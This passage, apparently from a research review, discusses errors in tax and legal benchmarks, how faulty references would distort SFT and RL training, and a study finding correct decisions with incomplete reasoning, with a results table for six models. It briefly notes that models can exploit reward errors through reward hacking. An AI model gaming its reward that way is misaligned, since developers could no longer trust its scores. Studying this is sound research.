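Correcting one line of the tax form cut Haiku's lead over Gemma from 14 problems (4.7 percentage points) to 4 (1.3 points). On LegalBench, the corrections changed the models' ranking. Similar errors could easily reverse a small difference between two training methods. On τ-bench's retail tasks, for example, Liu and colleagues' internalised model beat the prompted one by two tasks out of 115. On DeonticBench's baggage problems, adding GRPO to SFT raised the score by less than two points.

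Larger differences in score are safer to trust, but only if the scorer treats both methods alike. A program usually gives an amount to the cent, while a model that answers directly may round to whole dollars. LegalBench's original scorer would therefore have given the program a very low score even if both methods were equally accurate.

The audit doesn't show how common these faults are, because Xiao and Cai chose accessible benchmarks and examined selected cases in many of them. They used language models to help with the review, and no tax or legal experts checked the findings. The rescoring covers one answer per question from each of three models. They did not rerun the comparisons of prompting, retrieval, SFT and RL, so the corrected ranking of those methods is unknown. Audits can also have faults. In the one that *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes, a planned change to the prompts never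 reached the scoring program for two benchmarks, so the test did not measure the effect of that change.

### Training on faulty references

A faulty reference does more damage if developers train on it. Dou and colleagues required the programs they used for SFT to reach the accepted answer, and the program for Alice and Bob reaches it. They also released their reference programs for others to train on. Fine-tuning on the Alice and Bob program would give a model double-counting as an example of correct work. RL on RuleArena's original tax answers would penalise the attempt that gave $703 and reinforce one that gave a refund of $387.

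In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) measured the effect of such errors in other fields. They used GRPO to train a Qwen model on mathematics problems whose reference answers were all wrong, and it scored 8% to 10% lower than when trained on correct answers. They also corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for writing database queries. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected set. The errors in the database examples were ordinary human mistakes, so that experiment is the closer parallel to a faulty policy benchmark.

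Other studies have found RL more tolerant of errors in the reward. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), these errors mainly slowed learning as long as the reward still carried some information. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong answers tied to particular questions gradually reduce accuracy. The worst errors are those a model can exploit through reward hacking.

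The missing zero rule affects every return on which credits exceed tax, so the error is systematic. A model trained on the original answers might lose little accuracy overall but learn to get these returns wrong. No experiment has yet compared training on the original and corrected versions of a policy benchmark.

### Correct decisions with incomplete reasons

Even with perfect references, a correct decision can rest on bad reasons. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two answers that both rightly reject a claim. One relies on a missed deadline, although a valid waiver had excused it. The other recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover the loss. An ordinary benchmark would score them equally, but the first model would wrongly reject a late claim that had a valid waiver and was covered.

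Zhao and colleagues collected 86,784 answers from six open models on policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions. A language model extracted the reasons stated in each chain-of-thought, and a program compared them with a reference. An answer counted as complete only if it used the right rules, judged every required condition correctly, supported those judgements with evidence, combined them properly and reached the right decision.

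| Model | Correct decisions (%) | Correct decisions with incomplete reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 49.1 | 48.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4 | 36.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7 | 24.8 |

The 40.2% average in the last column can include correct decisions reached by valid reasoning, so it is not the share of correct decisions that were lucky. If a benefit has three conditions and the applicant fails one, a model can validly refuse without discussing the other two, but Zhao and colleagues would call its reasons incomplete. Telling the models to cover every condition lowered the average by only one or two points, so the wording of the original prompt explains little of the gap. Three legal professionals reviewed 720 answers under the same strict standard, and their majority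 verdict matched the automatic label 87% of the time. The references may also contain errors, since three of the four sets of problems come from benchmarks in which Xiao and Cai found defects.

Existing judge models are poor at spotting incomplete reasons. Given two correct answers, only one of which had complete reasons, the best of 18 judges and reward models rated the complete one higher only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56%. A developer who adds such a judge to an RL reward therefore can't count on it to penalise a correct decision reached by skipping an exception.

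Zhao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model as a judge on their completeness labels. It rated the complete answer higher 69% of the time, compared with 59% for the same model trained only on whether decisions were correct. But when each version picked the best of 16 answers, the share of picks with complete reasons was only slightly higher for the version trained on completeness (60.7%) than for the other (59.5%). The researchers did not test the new judge as a reward for RL.
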